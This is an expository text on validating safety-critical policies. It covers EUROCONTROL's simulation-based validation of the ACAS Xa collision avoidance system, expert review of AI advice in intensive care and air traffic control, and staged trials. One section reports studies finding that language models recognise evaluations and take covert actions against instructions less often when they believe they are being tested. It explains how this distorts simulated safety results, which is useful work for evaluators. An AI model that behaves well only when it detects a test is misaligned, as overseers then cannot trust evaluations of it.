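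Air traffic in Europe is different enough to need its own model. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, built one from 12 million flight hours of radar data. The data covered nine countries, and nearly all of them came from 2015 and 2016. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes the model. ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS on large aircraft, and Change Proposal 1 is a revision of it.

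The radar data contained 1,593,110 encounters, but only 22,876 were close enough to use in the model for safety tests. In some of these, pilots had changed course because of TCAS. EUROCONTROL removed the effect of these manoeuvres when the radar had recorded an advisory, because otherwise the simulated flights "without any system" would have included some of the benefit of TCAS.

Even these encounters included too few dangerous ones to compare two good systems. The model therefore generates new encounters with the same statistical patterns, but makes the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally. EUROCONTROL reasons that when two aircraft come this close, only chance keeps them from passing directly over one another. TCAS and ACAS Xa change only altitude, so any of these encounters could end in a near-collision, which engineers define as being less than 500 feet apart horizontally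 and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. EUROCONTROL generated 9 million such encounters for its safety tests and estimates that they are equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, about 15 times as many as the 26-year test would provide.

The main result is the risk ratio, here the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without any system. Near-collisions are used in place of collisions, and Katz and colleagues estimate that less than 1 in 10 of them ends in a collision. Comparing two systems by their risk ratios assumes that this proportion is about the same for both.

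Running both systems on the same encounters also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old system fails in 50 of 100,000 encounters and the new one fails in 40. If each system faced a different set of encounters, two equally safe systems would produce a gap at least this large in the new one's favour about 15% of the time. If they faced the same set and both failed in 38 of the same encounters, then only the old system failed in 12 others and only the new one failed in 2. Equally safe systems would produce a split at least that favourable to the new one less than 1% of the time.

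### Rare-event sampling and stress testing

Some differences in safety are too small to detect even with millions of encounters. EUROCONTROL calculates that it would take about 420 million encounters to show that ACAS Xa is safer than TCAS at high altitude when both aircraft are equipped, because hardly any near-collisions would occur with either system.

*Rare-event sampling* reduces the number of simulations needed by generating dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality, then correcting for this with the same weights that importance sampling uses in counterfactual evaluation. Engineers can choose which encounters to generate, whereas a hospital has to use the records its staff produced.

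Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves a sudden late manoeuvre by the other aircraft, and the system fails in 1% of these and never in the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. If engineers simulate 100,000 encounters, with late manoeuvres as frequent as in real flight, they will see one failure on average and have a 37% chance of seeing none.

Now suppose they generate the same number but give half of them a late manoeuvre. Late manoeuvres are then 500 times as common as in reality, so each one gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. The engineers can expect 500 failures among these 50,000 encounters, and the estimated failure rate is

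500 × 0.002 / 100,000 = 1 in 100,000

The standard error is only about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million encounters to be as precise.

The method works only if the engineers know which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the system also fails in 1 of every 50,000 ordinary encounters, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling of 100,000 encounters would have only about a 5% chance of missing every failure. The improved method simulates only 50,000 ordinary encounters, so it has a 37% chance of missing the new kind of failure entirely. The estimated rate would then be 1 in 100,000, with a small standard error.

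Engineers can use a computer to search for dangerous encounters. In the *cross-entropy method*, the computer simulates a batch of encounters, selects those that came closest to failure, generates more like them, and repeats the process. This helps when small changes to an encounter bring it gradually closer to failure, but it can miss a separate kind of failure that no encounter in the early batches came close to.

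*Adaptive stress testing* searches for individual failures instead of estimating how often they occur. It uses reinforcement learning to control the simulated surroundings, such as how the other aircraft accelerates each second. The program receives a higher reward for bringing the aircraft close together and a lower one for using unlikely events. If it can cause a near-collision with either three manoeuvres that each have a 1 in 10 chance or one that has a 1 in 100,000 chance, it will select the three, because their combined chance is 1 in 1,000. Engineers therefore see the most plausible failures first. Collision avoidance was one of the first uses of the technique, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars and large language models.

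A stress test can show that a system fails, but a test that finds no failures may have been too short. For narrow questions, a mathematical proof can cover every case within its assumptions. Some researchers have compressed the ACAS X table into a neural network, and verification tools can then check, for example, that the network always recommends the upward direction when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. However, pilots may not behave as assumed in the proof.

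### The European validation

EUROCONTROL compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1 between 2020 and 2022. It simulated about 140 million combinations of encounters and system behaviours, which took about three months on rented computers. It also ran both systems on encounters taken directly from radar data, to measure how often pilots and air traffic controllers would have to deal with each system's advice.

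Pilots who receive too many needless advisories may start to ignore them. In a common case, an aircraft climbs to level off 1,000 feet below another, as its controller intended, but TCAS projects that the climb will continue and issues an advisory. In the radar encounters where one aircraft levelled off near another in level flight, ACAS Xa reduced advisories by 86%.

The table gives the main results. Lower figures are better in every row except the one on very close encounters. Where ACAS Xa has two figures, the lower one applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its own position, which lets ACAS Xa track it more accurately.

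| Measure | TCAS II 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all simulated encounters | 4.9% | 3.7% or 4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped but one pilot ignores the advisory | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Advisories in 12 million flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, 5,000 to 13,500 feet | 0.36% | 0.40% or 0.46% |
| Very close encounters in which the system advised a manoeuvre | 84 of 86 | 73 of 86 |
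| Deviations of over 300 feet, other aircraft unequipped | 71 | 99 |
| Advisories to aircraft that were levelling off slowly, as recommended | 1 | 6 |
| Advisories with a late or missing traffic alert, other aircraft unequipped | 71 | 104 |

ACAS Xa did better on the first three measures and worse on the other five. The increase in risk between 5,000 and 13,500 feet came mostly from "vertical chase" encounters, in which both aircraft are climbing or descending in the same direction. ACAS Xa sometimes issued a level-off instruction that took one aircraft through the other's altitude and caused a near-collision that would not otherwise have happened.

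The increase is statistically clear but small in absolute terms. Without any collision-avoidance system, the simulated encounters produced 3,835 near-collisions, about 2,280 of them between two aircraft that would normally carry one. With either system, only about 4 of those remained. The overall risk ratio of 4.9% for TCAS corresponds to about 188 near-collisions, so nearly all the remaining risk came from encounters in which the other aircraft had no system. EUROCONTROL calculates that the increase disappears if more than 1 in 18 pilots fail to follow their advisories in such encounters, because ACAS Xa handles non-compliance better. It adds that operational studies suggest the true proportion is higher.

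However, when EUROCONTROL added the largest sensor errors that the standards allow, ACAS Xa had a 39% higher risk than TCAS across all encounters in the same altitude band with aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The confidence level was 94%, just below EUROCONTROL's target of 95%.

The very close encounters show how hard it can be to apply acceptance criteria after the results are in. A European research programme had published the criteria in 2015, and one absolute requirement was that the system advise a manoeuvre in at least 95% of these encounters. TCAS met it, but ACAS Xa, at 85%, did not. Working groups from the American and European standards bodies nevertheless accepted the result as a trade-off for fewer advisories and a lower collision risk. In all the encounters without advisories, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no substantial effect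 on collisions.

ACAS Xa met seven of the ten top-priority criteria at least partly, failed two at least partly, and showed no significant difference on the remaining one. In June 2022 EUROCONTROL recommended that Europe accept it, and advised that training material should tell pilots to expect some very close encounters without an advisory. The recommendation seems reasonable, since the criteria were meant to guide the design rather than to decide on deployment. But an organisation that calls a requirement absolute and then waives it will find it harder to refuse the next exception. Organisations would do better to state beforehand which failures a good overall result can excuse.

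### Flight tests and approval

The ACAS Xa team also flew the system in real aircraft, mainly to check the simulator. In two major test campaigns, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, all arranged to keep the aircraft safely apart. If real aircraft and pilots respond to an advisory as simulated ones do, the results of millions of simulated encounters become more credible. There were too few test encounters to measure the failure rate of such a reliable system. By the rule of three, even 279 successes would show only that the rate is probably below about 1%. The team also found several performance problems and learned what pilots thought of the alerts.

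In a later evaluation, airline pilots flew with ACAS Xa for nine months in ordinary traffic across the United States. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Katz and colleagues note that a similar trial of TCAS had uncovered several surveillance problems.

The simulations left a gap in the testing of the tracking software. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that it tested the part of ACAS Xa that chooses advisories on the equivalent of billions of flight hours, while engineers had tested the tracking part on only tens of thousands of hours. Two recent faults in the tracking software of TCAS units had gone unnoticed during careful validation and took more than a year to detect and correct.

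RTCA, an American standards body, published the standard for ACAS Xa in October 2018. The standard includes the decision logic as computer code, so that every manufacturer's product gives the same advice. In February 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued the technical order setting requirements for equipment that uses the version with Change Proposal 1. The International Civil Aviation Organization later amended its standards to allow ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1.

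European Union rules still allowed only version 7.1, so aircraft could not legally use ACAS Xa in the EU's common airspace. *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), an opinion from the EU's aviation safety regulator, EASA, proposed letting airlines use either system. EASA had consulted the public on the idea in May 2023. The decision to change the law rested with the European Commission. The proposal did not include a related version, ACAS Xo, because nobody had yet assessed it for European airspace.

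Large aircraft must still carry TCAS, according to Katz and colleagues (October 2025), who expect it to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives. The two systems therefore have to work together. When an aircraft with TCAS meets one with ACAS X, the one with the lower radio address chooses first and sends the other "do not climb" or "do not descend". EUROCONTROL also tested these mixed pairs and, with realistic equipment, found no significant overall difference in risk. However, its modelling suggests that while both systems are in use, pilots will more often have to cross the other aircraft's altitude, which some are reluctant to do when advised.

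### When design and test share the same assumptions

A computer that searches for the best policy in a model will exploit any errors in the model. For example, if the model's aircraft never turn sharply, the policy may leave too little room for real aircraft that do. Testing the policy in a second model with the same error would not reveal the problem.

The European validation provides some protection, because it used its own simulator and different radar data from the American work. Two other groups checked samples of the encounters with their own simulators. But the European model was adapted from one from Lincoln Laboratory, the American institute that pioneered ACAS X and was also one of the two groups that checked the samples. The two models could therefore share mistakes about how aircraft behave.

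Comparing simulated encounters with recorded ones is a stronger check, and on some measures the two disagreed. When the other aircraft had no collision-avoidance system, the encounters recorded by radar showed 39% more large altitude deviations with ACAS Xa than with TCAS, but EUROCONTROL's model of everyday traffic showed 31% fewer. Both results had a confidence level of at least 99%. EUROCONTROL trusted the radar data, which it considered less open to distortion, and also disregarded the model's results for deviations of more than 600 feet.

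The radar and model results also differed for advisories to level off that take an aircraft through the other's altitude, the kind that caused extra near-collisions in the safety tests. Against unequipped aircraft, these advisories were five times as common with ACAS Xa as with TCAS in the radar encounters, but about a quarter less common in the model. Generating more encounters from the model would have increased confidence in the wrong answer without correcting it, just as adding more patients to a study does not correct confounding.

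These disagreements do not show that the safety results are wrong, because those results came from a different version of the model. Both sources also showed that ACAS Xa greatly reduces the number of advisories, by 60% in the radar encounters and 44% in the model. But the recorded encounters were not dangerous enough to confirm the near-collision figures, which are the most important and the hardest to check.

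Collision avoidance is also unusually well suited to simulation. Engineers understand aircraft motion well, an encounter lasts about 70 seconds, and the system can give only a small number of instructions. A hospital that wanted to test the vasopressin rule this way would need a model of how very ill patients respond to treatment over several days, and the one Gottesman and colleagues built was far too optimistic.

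### Pilots who respond late or not at all

In most of EUROCONTROL's simulations, the pilot waits exactly five seconds after an advisory and then climbs or descends as instructed. TCAS is built on the same assumption, so these simulations test it under ideal conditions. ACAS X is designed to allow for varying delays, so its advantage over TCAS may be larger with real pilots than in the simulations.

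EUROCONTROL's simulator, which the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the Spanish company Everis developed, is *agent-based*. It models the behaviour of each pilot and aircraft separately, so engineers can change how one pilot responds and leave everything else the same. EUROCONTROL used it to test what happens when one of the two pilots ignores the advisory. The risk ratio for TCAS rises from less than 0.2% when both pilots comply to 3.9% when one does not. With ACAS Xa it is 2.1%, about 47% lower.

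In a separate test of encounters like the one at Überlingen, ACAS Xa reduced the risk by about 70% compared with TCAS. But EUROCONTROL did not test pilots who respond late, climb too gently, or follow only some kinds of advice. A pilot who responds after ten seconds may be more dangerous than one who never responds, because by then the opposite manoeuvre may be needed.

EUROCONTROL's figures suggest that whether pilots follow advisories and whether the equipment is working matter more than the choice between the two systems. EUROCONTROL estimates, from observed near-collisions and earlier studies, that Europe would have a mid-air collision about every 3 years without TCAS and has one about every 10 years with it. That implies a risk ratio of about 30%, whereas the simulations give 4.9%, which would mean a collision about every 60 years. The estimate is rough, but most of the gap probably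 comes from pilots who do not follow advisories and from equipment that fails or is switched off. EUROCONTROL also says that getting pilots to follow advisories would improve safety more than improving the advisories themselves.

Simulation is therefore better at comparing two systems than at predicting how many accidents will happen with either. Even the comparison assumes that pilots trust both systems equally. If ACAS Xa gives fewer needless advisories, pilots may follow the remaining ones more often, and the real benefit would be larger than the simulated one. It would be smaller if a few close passes without any warning made pilots doubt the system.

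### Situations that are missing from the model

Every encounter model leaves something out. EUROCONTROL compares searching for hidden weaknesses to looking for black swans, because failing to find one does not prove that none exist. When a system prevents nearly all near-collisions, a single unmodelled type of encounter could account for most of the remaining risk.

After the Überlingen accident, which killed 71 people, engineers found that version 7.0 of TCAS performed very poorly in vertical chases when one pilot did not respond. The European encounter model of the time did not represent such encounters adequately, so EUROCONTROL built a special model for them. Version 7.1 later corrected the problem.

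The present model also contains no future traffic patterns, and its data are mostly from 2015 and 2016. EUROCONTROL did not simulate encounters between three or more aircraft because European radar had recorded too few to build a reliable model. Fewer than 1% of advisories involve two intruders. American tests with artificial examples of these encounters favoured ACAS Xa, but nobody knows how closely the examples resemble real ones.

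Before deployment, the most useful precaution is to test the system on encounters harsher than those in real traffic. ACAS Xa did better than TCAS in these tests, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that it will handle unexpected situations better. After deployment, regulators can monitor how the system performs. Both systems broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory, and organisations in the United States and Europe collect these messages along with the radar tracks of nearby aircraft. EUROCONTROL recommended close monitoring of ACAS Xa from its first day in service, partly because of what EUROCONTROL's own validation could not cover.

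Monitoring advisories provides evidence quickly because there are many of them. EUROCONTROL's simulations suggest more than 600 in 12 million flight hours even with ACAS Xa, while a collision might not happen for years. But this monitoring will not show what happens to aircraft outside the system's scope. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended and that the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters.

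### Recommenders that can recognise a test

ACAS X gives the same advice for the same inputs, whether they come from a simulator or a real aircraft. A large language model may respond differently in tests than in real use, because its input often contains clues that a case is artificial, such as an unusually tidy description or a question with an obvious right answer.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models did better on transcripts in which an AI system carried out a task than on ordinary conversations.

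Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues, found evidence that it does. The models were less likely to take covert actions against their instructions when their written reasoning showed that they thought they were being tested. Neither study examined advice to hospitals or airlines, and models have changed since, so the size of the effect in those settings is unknown.

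Even a moderate effect could make a simulation misleading. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of real cases, but recognises 80% of simulated cases as tests and always gives safe advice in those. The simulation will show dangerous advice in only 1% of cases. Running ten times as many cases would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

Engineers can give the model fewer clues that it is being tested by building test cases from real records, in the format it would receive in service. They can also add obvious signs of a test to some cases and leave them out of otherwise identical ones. If the model's advice changes, the simulation results do not carry over to real use. If it stays the same, the model may still be responding to clues present in both versions.

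## What expert review can and cannot detect

Past records and simulations leave questions that only people who know the work can answer, such as whether doctors acted on something missing from the files, or whether real pilots would fly as the simulated ones do. Organisations therefore ask experienced staff to review a new policy, but the staff's objections alone may not be enough reason to reject it.

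### The argument for an expert veto

The argument has three premises:

1. Experts know the hazards of their work.
2. If a recommendation is sound, someone can explain it to them.
3. What they still reject after hearing the explanation is probably wrong.

If all three hold, an organisation should not adopt a policy that its experts reject.

Experts know the hazards that appear quickly. A doctor who gives too much norepinephrine sees the blood pressure climb within minutes. Experts learn much less from slow or hidden harm. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, only the comparison with a placebo revealed that the heart drugs were killing people. Experts also learn little from experience about actions nobody takes. A doctor who always starts vasopressin late knows how those patients fare, but not how they would have fared with an earlier start.

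Experts also disagree. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, gave intensive care doctors the same simulated sepsis patients. On average, a doctor's dose differed from the group's mean by 217 millilitres per hour for fluid and 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute for norepinephrine. A veto may therefore depend on who sits on the committee. Doctors at the Pennsylvania hospitals in the vasopressin study might well call the learned rule's timing reckless, while the Californian doctors would see little difference from their own practice.

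The premise about explanation holds for some recommendations. A short calculation can show why ACAS X sometimes delays an alert, but nobody can summarise its whole table this way. Experts can't always explain their own sound decisions either. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) reports that air traffic controllers had difficulty saying why they chose a particular way to separate two aircraft, and often called the choice "obvious". An organisation that rejected everything its staff could not explain would have to give up a good deal of established practice.

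### How much a rejection should count

Experts' rejections can be probably right even when their opinion adds very little. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 departures from practice, of which 200 (20%) are improvements and 800 are not. Experts reject 80% of the bad departures (640) and 60% of the good ones (120). Of the 760 they reject, 84% are bad, compared with 80% of all the proposals. Their rejection therefore lowers the chance that a departure is good only from 20% to about 16%.

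The experts' acceptance is more informative. They accept 80 good departures and 160 bad ones, so the chance that an accepted departure is good rises to 33%. Even so, an organisation that adopted everything its experts accepted would adopt two bad departures for every good one and miss 60% of the good ones.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of good after rejection = odds of good before × (share of good ones rejected / share of bad ones rejected)

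Here the odds are 0.25 × (0.6 / 0.8) = 0.1875, or a probability of about 16%. A rejection is strong evidence only if experts reject bad departures much more often than good ones. The table shows how the result changes with how well they can tell the two apart.

| Share of bad departures rejected | Share of good departures rejected | Chance that a rejected departure is good | Chance that an accepted departure is good |
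|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 16% | 33% |
| 90% | 20% | 5% | 67% |

The experts in the last two rows each reject 760 of the 1,000 departures, so an organisation can't judge its reviewers by how often they object. It would have to test them on proposals whose merits it already knows.

More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If three experts from the second row judge independently and all reject a departure, the chance that it is good falls to about 10%, but that chance stays at 16% if they trained together and object to the same things. Knight and Leveson found the same problem with separately written programs.

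How informative a rejection is also depends on earlier testing. Suppose earlier tests have removed so many bad proposals that half of those reaching the committee are improvements. If the rejection rates stay the same, the probability that a proposal is an improvement falls from 50% to 43% after a rejection, which is still higher than it was for most proposals before testing. The rejection rates would probably change too, because the tests would have removed some proposals with the faults that experts spot most easily.

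### Do doctors stop unsafe doses?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured both rejection rates in a mock intensive care room at Imperial College London. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care doctors assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. The doctor then saw an AI recommendation, could revise the doses, and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the doses it recommended automatically.

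The researchers invented the recommendations, in the same form as the AI Clinician's. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The doctors had heard that the system did well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on current patients. A hospital considering a learned policy is in roughly the same position.

The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure also counts cases in which a doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the AI. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe dose gave in.

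If doctors reviewed the 1,000 departures in the earlier example with these rejection rates, the share of good departures would fall to 8% among those they rejected and rise to 51% among those they accepted. That is much better than the hypothetical experts' results, but real reviewers would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the unsafe doses may have been easier to catch because they were extreme. The safe doses were also closer to what doctors ordinarily prescribe, so the experiment could not show how doctors would react to a dose that was both unusual and beneficial.

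A more basic limitation is that specialists helped decide which doses counted as unsafe. The researchers designed the unsafe doses so that most clinicians would find them inappropriate, and a panel of intensive care doctors confirmed the choices. The experiment therefore measured whether individual doctors agreed with other experts. If the whole profession were wrong about a dose, the doctors and the panel would make the same mistake, and their agreement would be counted as a success. Festor and colleagues recognise this problem, since nobody knows the right doses in sepsis. They describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system gives better results on average but sometimes errs, and staff lack the context to tell a novel improvement from a mistake.

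### Do controllers accept their own solutions?

An expert may reject advice because it is bad or because it is unfamiliar. To tell these reasons apart, researchers need advice they know will work. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports an experiment of this kind with 16 professional air traffic controllers, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the full results.

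The controllers first managed simulated traffic in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close together, and changed their headings or speeds to separate them. About three weeks later, they handled the same situations again, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed, and received advice from a system they believed was automated. Half of the 512 pieces of advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half gave a colleague's different solution. All the advice would have kept the aircraft apart. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

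The expert reviewers rejected 43.4% of their colleagues' solutions, which were workable but differed from their own. This suggests that experts object to many sound proposals merely because they would have done something else. The reviewers also rejected 25% of their own solutions when these were replayed to them (64 of 256), so they will object to some proposals however good they are.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often a committee would reject good advice. The controllers had heard that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and the researchers had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. A rejection therefore meant only that the controller preferred another solution. The controllers also had just 15 seconds to answer, whereas a committee might have weeks.

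Time pressure also seems to have affected acceptance. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate the advice when they were busy, so some of those acceptances are weak evidence of its quality.

Later experiments found a weaker preference for familiar solutions. In the 2015 study by Westin and colleagues, nine Swedish trainees accepted 78% of the advice that matched their own style and 67% of the advice that did not. With a sample of 36, that gap could easily be due to chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice. Some participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

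In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues compared three kinds of advice in simulations with 34 Italian and Swedish air traffic controllers. One kind imitated the individual controller, another the group, and a computer optimised the third without regard to anyone's habits. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario and least with it in one Swedish scenario. The optimised solutions kept aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and over 10 in Sweden, and controllers tended to respond better when the distance was close to the one they preferred. Experts do respond to a recommendation's content, but they may be comparing it with their own preferences rather than with what is safe.

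### When the machine answers first

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer too early may stop judging independently. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant reviewed ten patients and rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were that each patient would need emergency care. Every case showed vital signs and laboratory results, and some also included an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, or both.

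Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which presumably means participants worried more about the stable patients than about the emergencies. The AI's notes did not support these wrong predictions, but participants followed them anyway. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it overwhelmed any effect the notes had.

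Doctors in the Imperial study resisted bad advice much better. They were more experienced, the bad advice was more extreme, and they had committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, any of which could explain the difference. They still changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's advice. Unsafe advice shifted their norepinephrine doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice.

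Organisations can reduce a recommendation's influence on reviewers by asking them, before they see it, to write down what they would do. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research in which this and similar measures made people think more independently, although users disliked using them.

Morey and colleagues argue that organisations should test people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor advice. An organisation could test its review committee similarly by mixing in proposals whose merits it already knows. Bad proposals are easy to invent, but good unconventional ones are harder to find because experts have usually heard of an idea once a trial has proved that it works.

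### Explanations a reviewer can check

An explanation lets a reviewer check the reason for a recommendation only if it makes a claim the reviewer can test without relying on the system. Suppose a system recommends vasopressin and reports 94% confidence. A doctor can't check that figure at the bedside. If the system instead reports that the patient's lactate has doubled since noon, the doctor can look at the laboratory results and may find that the second sample came from another patient. Explanations that can't be tested this way can still make a recommendation more persuasive.

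A convincing explanation is evidence for a recommendation only if good recommendations are more likely than bad ones to have one. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a system can produce a convincing explanation for 95% of the good departures and 90% of the bad ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that a departure is good from 20% to only 21%. Suppose instead that reviewers can check the reasons an explanation gives, and that the reasons pass the check for 90% of the good departures and 30% of the bad ones. Passing the check then raises the chance from 20% to 43%.

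The Imperial researchers showed four explanations with each recommendation:

- how much better the system rated its own dose than the alternatives
- how it expected the dose to change the patient's risk of death
- the five measurements that had influenced it most
- the three past cases that had influenced it most

The first two come from the system's own calculations, so if its model is wrong, they will probably be wrong too. The list of measurements is easier to check, because a doctor might notice that one is out of date. The past cases could reveal a poor comparison, but only to a doctor who had time to study them.

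Nagendran and colleagues used cameras in glasses to track where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors' gaze rested on the AI screen about 960 times in unsafe cases and 700 times in safe ones. They paid the explanations little extra attention in unsafe cases, though the study was too small to rule out a real increase. They also showed no sign of going back to the chart or monitor to find out why the advice was wrong. The doctors rated explanations in general 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but a doctor's rating of any of the four types did not correlate with how often that doctor looked at it. Reviewers' own reports are therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped them find errors.

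An explanation that works well may reduce agreement. In the experiment with Italian and Swedish controllers, the fullest explanation stated how far apart the advice would keep the aircraft. Westin and colleagues had expected more information to make controllers more receptive, but the results suggested the opposite, if anything. Controllers who preferred a similar distance tended to respond as well as before or better, while those who preferred a very different one tended to respond worse, because the explanation had shown them what they disagreed with. An organisation that chooses explanations by how much they increase acceptance might discard this one, even though it helped controllers identify their disagreement.

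Some systems provide facts instead of defending a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues tested one with 32 professional pilots who had to choose an airport for an emergency landing or other diversion. One version recommended up to three airports. Another recommended none, but highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, at nearby airports throughout the flight. The pilots could compare these warnings with the weather reports, and the warnings were useful whichever airport they favoured. With these warnings, pilots thought more about matters that the system had not covered. They also decided faster when the system combined the warnings with recommendations.

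Even when reviewers confirm the reason given for an action, that reason may not justify the action. Doctors in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial could see on a monitor that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but they could not check at the bedside whether this reduced deaths. The assumption that it did was wrong.

### Faults that reviewers can demonstrate

Review is most useful for faults that an expert can point out without predicting how patients or flights will turn out.

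Expert review can detect when a policy ignores a constraint that everyone in the job knows about. Before Westin's first experiment, controllers tried an early version of the display and found several shortcomings. For example, airliners at high altitude fly close to their performance limits and have little room to change speed, so the researchers redesigned the display around changes of heading. Similarly, an intensive care doctor would probably ask how the vasopressin rule treats patients whose families have agreed to no further treatment, a decision that the program's hourly measurements did not include.

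Reviewers can also find a wrong objective. The Bottom Line showed that, under the vasopressin program's points for survival and death, a patient who recovered quickly could score no higher than one who died later. Reviewers could see this flaw without outcome data because they understood what intensive care is for.

Other policies call for actions that staff cannot carry out as intended. Festor and colleagues note that intensive care doctors seldom prescribe an exact hourly dose of norepinephrine. They usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output, and the nurse adjusts the dose to reach it. If a policy fixed the dose every hour, nurses would have to either depart from it or stop responding to changes between orders. A nurse could quickly point out this problem, which would not be apparent from a program that learned from recorded doses.

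A demonstrated fault is much stronger evidence against a departure than general disapproval. Suppose reviewers can demonstrate a fault in 40% of the bad departures and 5% of the good ones. A departure with a demonstrated fault has only a 3% chance of being an improvement, compared with 16% for one that the experts in the first example simply rejected. If reviewers find no fault, the chance rises from 20% to 28%. Engineers also learn from a demonstrated fault what to repair, and the corrected policy may be a good one.

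Organisations should ask reviewers to give reasons for their objections, and check those reasons. They shouldn't ignore an objection that comes without reasons, because an experienced nurse, for example, may have noticed something she cannot yet put into words. They should investigate such an objection further, but not treat it as proof that the policy is harmful.

Reviewers are least able to judge small differences in outcomes. If a new rule for vasopressin reduced mortality from 40% to 38%, a doctor who treats 50 such patients a year would see about 19 deaths instead of 20. No doctor could notice that from experience, so a doctor's approval or objection can't establish whether the rule saves lives.

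## Staged trials: from silent running to routine use

A policy that does well on past records, in simulation and in committee review may still fail in use. Laboratory results may reach it too late, staff may ignore it, or patients may respond in ways that nobody modelled. An organisation can discover such problems only by trying the policy on live cases, and it can limit the harm by gradually increasing the policy's influence over decisions.

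Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy in an *evidence ladder* with six rungs. The first four are defining the problem, checking whether past records can support a comparison, estimating the policy's value, and stress testing it. The fifth is a prospective study, which tests the policy on new cases, and the sixth is monitoring after launch. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones but don't replace them. If a program's score rewards the wrong thing, a well-run trial that uses the same score will repeat the mistake.

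### The six stages

Zhao recommends moving from replay through silent running and limited advice to a controlled study, as far as the risks allow. With a stage for systems that act on their own, and one for routine use, that makes six:

1. In a *replay*, engineers run the system on past cases, giving it only what staff knew at the time. If a blood test from 9:00 reached the ward at 10:30, the system must not see it before 10:30.
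2. In a *silent trial*, the system runs on live cases, but the people who decide cannot see its recommendations.
3. Next, staff see the advice and may override it.
4. Under *limited authority*, the system acts without asking, but only in certain cases or within certain bounds. A pump might change a dose by up to 10%, for example.
5. In a *controlled comparison*, researchers assign cases or whole hospitals to the new policy or to established practice, preferably at random.
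6. In routine use, the organisation follows the policy everywhere it applies and monitors the results.

The table gives reasonable conditions for moving between stages, though each organisation has to put its own numbers on them.

| Stage | Question | Who could be harmed | Advance if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Is the advice sensible on past cases? | Nobody | Reviewers can demonstrate no serious fault | The system breaks a fixed safety rule |
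| Silent trial | Does the system work on live data? | Nobody, if the advice stays hidden | Advice arrives in time and resembles the replay | Data go missing, or the advice changes sharply |
| Advice with overrides | When do staff follow it? | Patients whose staff accept bad advice | Staff catch unsafe advice and use the rest | Staff accept unsafe advice, or it causes serious harm |
| Limited authority | Can it act safely without approval? | Everyone within the limits | It stays within bounds, and staff can take over | It exceeds a bound, or a takeover fails |
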